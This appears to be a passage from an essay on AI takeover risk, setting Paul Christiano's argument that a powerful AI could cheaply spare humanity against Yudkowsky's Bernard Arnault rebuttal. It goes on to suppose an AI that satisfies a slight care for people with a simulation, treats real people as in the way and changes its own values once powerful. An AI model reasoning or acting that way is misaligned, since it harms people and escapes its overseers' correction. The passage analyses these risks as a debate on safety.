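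The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2023 exchange with Soares that an AI with access to the resources of space could spare humanity while giving up very little, so even a slight preference for our survival could be enough. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. In the regions model, $G$ is then tiny compared with everything else the AI could have, and $\Delta$ needs to be only slightly larger. The text used to train AI models and the behavior developers reward both reflect a great deal of concern for human welfare, so it would be surprising if training left none of it in the models.

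Yudkowsky answered the point about sunlight in a 2024 essay. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault was worth about \$170 billion, and he won't give \$77 to anyone who asks, though that is about the same fraction of his fortune as the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Christiano's side can reply that rich people do give money away, usually to causes they care about much less than themselves. The Bit Universe offers the better answer. An AI with a slight preference for something resembling people might satisfy it with something that takes fewer resources, such as a simulation that never complains, and the people would still be in the way. Christiano's argument requires the AI to care a little about people as they are, with the lives they want, and to keep caring after it has become powerful enough to change itself.
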